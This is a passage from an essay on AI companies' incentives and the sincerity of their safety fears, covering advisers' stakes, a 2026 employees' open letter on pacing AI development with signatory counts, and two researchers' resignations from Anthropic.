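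All three have stakes. Schmidt was an early investor in Anthropic. Wang ran Scale AI, which sells to the Pentagon, and later moved to Meta. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety and has advised both Scale AI and xAI. Their advice about military AI favors Scale AI's business, but stopping everyone from building superintelligence would have limited companies they were connected with. Schmidt also chaired the commission that said in 2021 that America must win, so his support for mutual restraint four years later is some evidence that he changed his mind.

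Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that deterrence would last, because better algorithms would eventually let developers build advanced AI without huge data centers that an enemy could find and attack. A government might also bomb a data center that it wrongly believed held a dangerous project. But they think deterrence might be worth the danger if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive victory were close.

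Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest case for an outright race, but he went on to run a fund that profits from investment in AI. Noah Smith is a better example of a supporter with little to gain. He hopes a comfortable American lead would make China more willing to cooperate.

Of these writers, those with little at stake still commonly support an American lead, but far fewer of them support going as fast as possible. Although the sample is tiny and not random, it suggests that a person can want America ahead for reasons unrelated to money, and that companies that also asked for speed needed an additional reason for it.

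### The employees' letter

Insiders who act against their own interests should provide better evidence than outsiders, because they know more. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to control it, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow it down together. They wanted the US government to help develop those tools.

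Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told her that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces one count by company from the first evening.

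| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign the letter as OpenAI's, though this estimate uses rough employee counts from LinkedIn, and many employees may not have heard of the letter by then. Anthropic's staff may understand the danger better, or the company may hire more people who already worry about it. Its chief executive had also signed.

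Amodei's signature weakens the letter as evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported Altman's claim that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. So an employee at either company could sign without defying anyone. The letter also did not commit anyone to anything or require any sacrifice from the companies.

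Some people may still have felt that signing was risky. In a copy of the list from the first day, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. A few who gave their names went further than their employers. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and now rather wished it were harder.

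The list also includes Ben Buchanan, the former Biden adviser who defends chip export controls, who signed as a consultant to Anthropic. He supported the controls while he was in government, so the job doesn't explain his view, but he now has a stake in the issue.

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter played down the danger. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz defends the cautious wording on the grounds that it brought in more signatures. It probably did, but that also makes a signature weak evidence of how worried the signatory was.

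We also can't infer from the letter what the companies would do. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, noted in September that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts, Axios reported. OpenAI's employees could sincerely want ways to slow AI down while its lobbyists opposed rules that might help.

### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon gave up more than the signatories did. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, where he resigned in September after four months. Anthropic employees start to receive their shares after six months, and Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left before any of his had vested. He said he no longer had anything to gain by raising Anthropic's valuation.

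Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so waiting two more months to resign could have made him a lot of money. Someone who cared only about money would have stayed and criticized the company afterwards. His resignation is strong evidence that he meant what he said, although he still owned shares in OpenAI and gained a large audience, with more than 115 million views of his post about leaving within about a day.

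In the post, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* quotes, he also denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, they understate their fears in public, as OpenAI's founders did with their fear of Google.

He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves. This is a critic's account of the argument for staying ahead, as he heard it from colleagues. He told WIRED that these colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

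Coxon also told Mills, in fairness to Anthropic, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though this weakened his own case. He worried that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that many of his former colleagues were terrified of the systems they were building. He said they felt trapped because they might take part in enormous harm if they continued, but less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as bad as the attack on Hugging Face.

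Benton wanted companies to report more incidents and accept independent checks. He thought merely holding progress at its current speed could be a success, but that companies that agreed to this among themselves would risk breaking antitrust law. His new employer, METR, evaluates AI companies and would become more important if governments took his advice. That gives him a stake in his proposals, though probably a smaller one than he had at Anthropic.

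The closest thing to a controlled comparison is the case of Evan Hubinger, Benton's former manager. Benton said Hubinger was sincere in publicly agreeing with Coxon, noting that he had worked on these problems since long before language models made money. Hubinger stayed even though he, like Benton and Coxon, fears a catastrophe, so the size of the danger alone doesn't explain the three men's choices.

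Hubinger may believe that he and Anthropic can reduce the danger by staying, while Coxon doubts it. Hubinger's job may also make that belief easier to hold. We can't tell from this comparison which explanation matters more, because it includes only three people and those who disagreed were free to leave.

Coxon and Benton make it hard to believe that employees at Anthropic are faking their fear of AI. Many of them would have to be fooling colleagues they work with every day, including some who later left and criticized the company. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI, because Coxon thought many people there had not taken the danger seriously.

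Neither resignation establishes what the people in charge believed. Coxon did not name the executives he had heard express fear, and he had been at Anthropic for only four months. A company whose leaders were insincere but recruited people by talking about safety would probably also have frightened employees. An executive who shares the staff's fears may still give them less weight than investors' expectations when deciding what to release.

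Coxon told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, and that it could help to justify pushing ahead, which would be motivated reasoning. This less famous remark may be his most useful one about how Anthropic makes decisions. Outsiders can partly check it by comparing what Anthropic says about its rivals with independent measurements of how close they are and how carefully they work.
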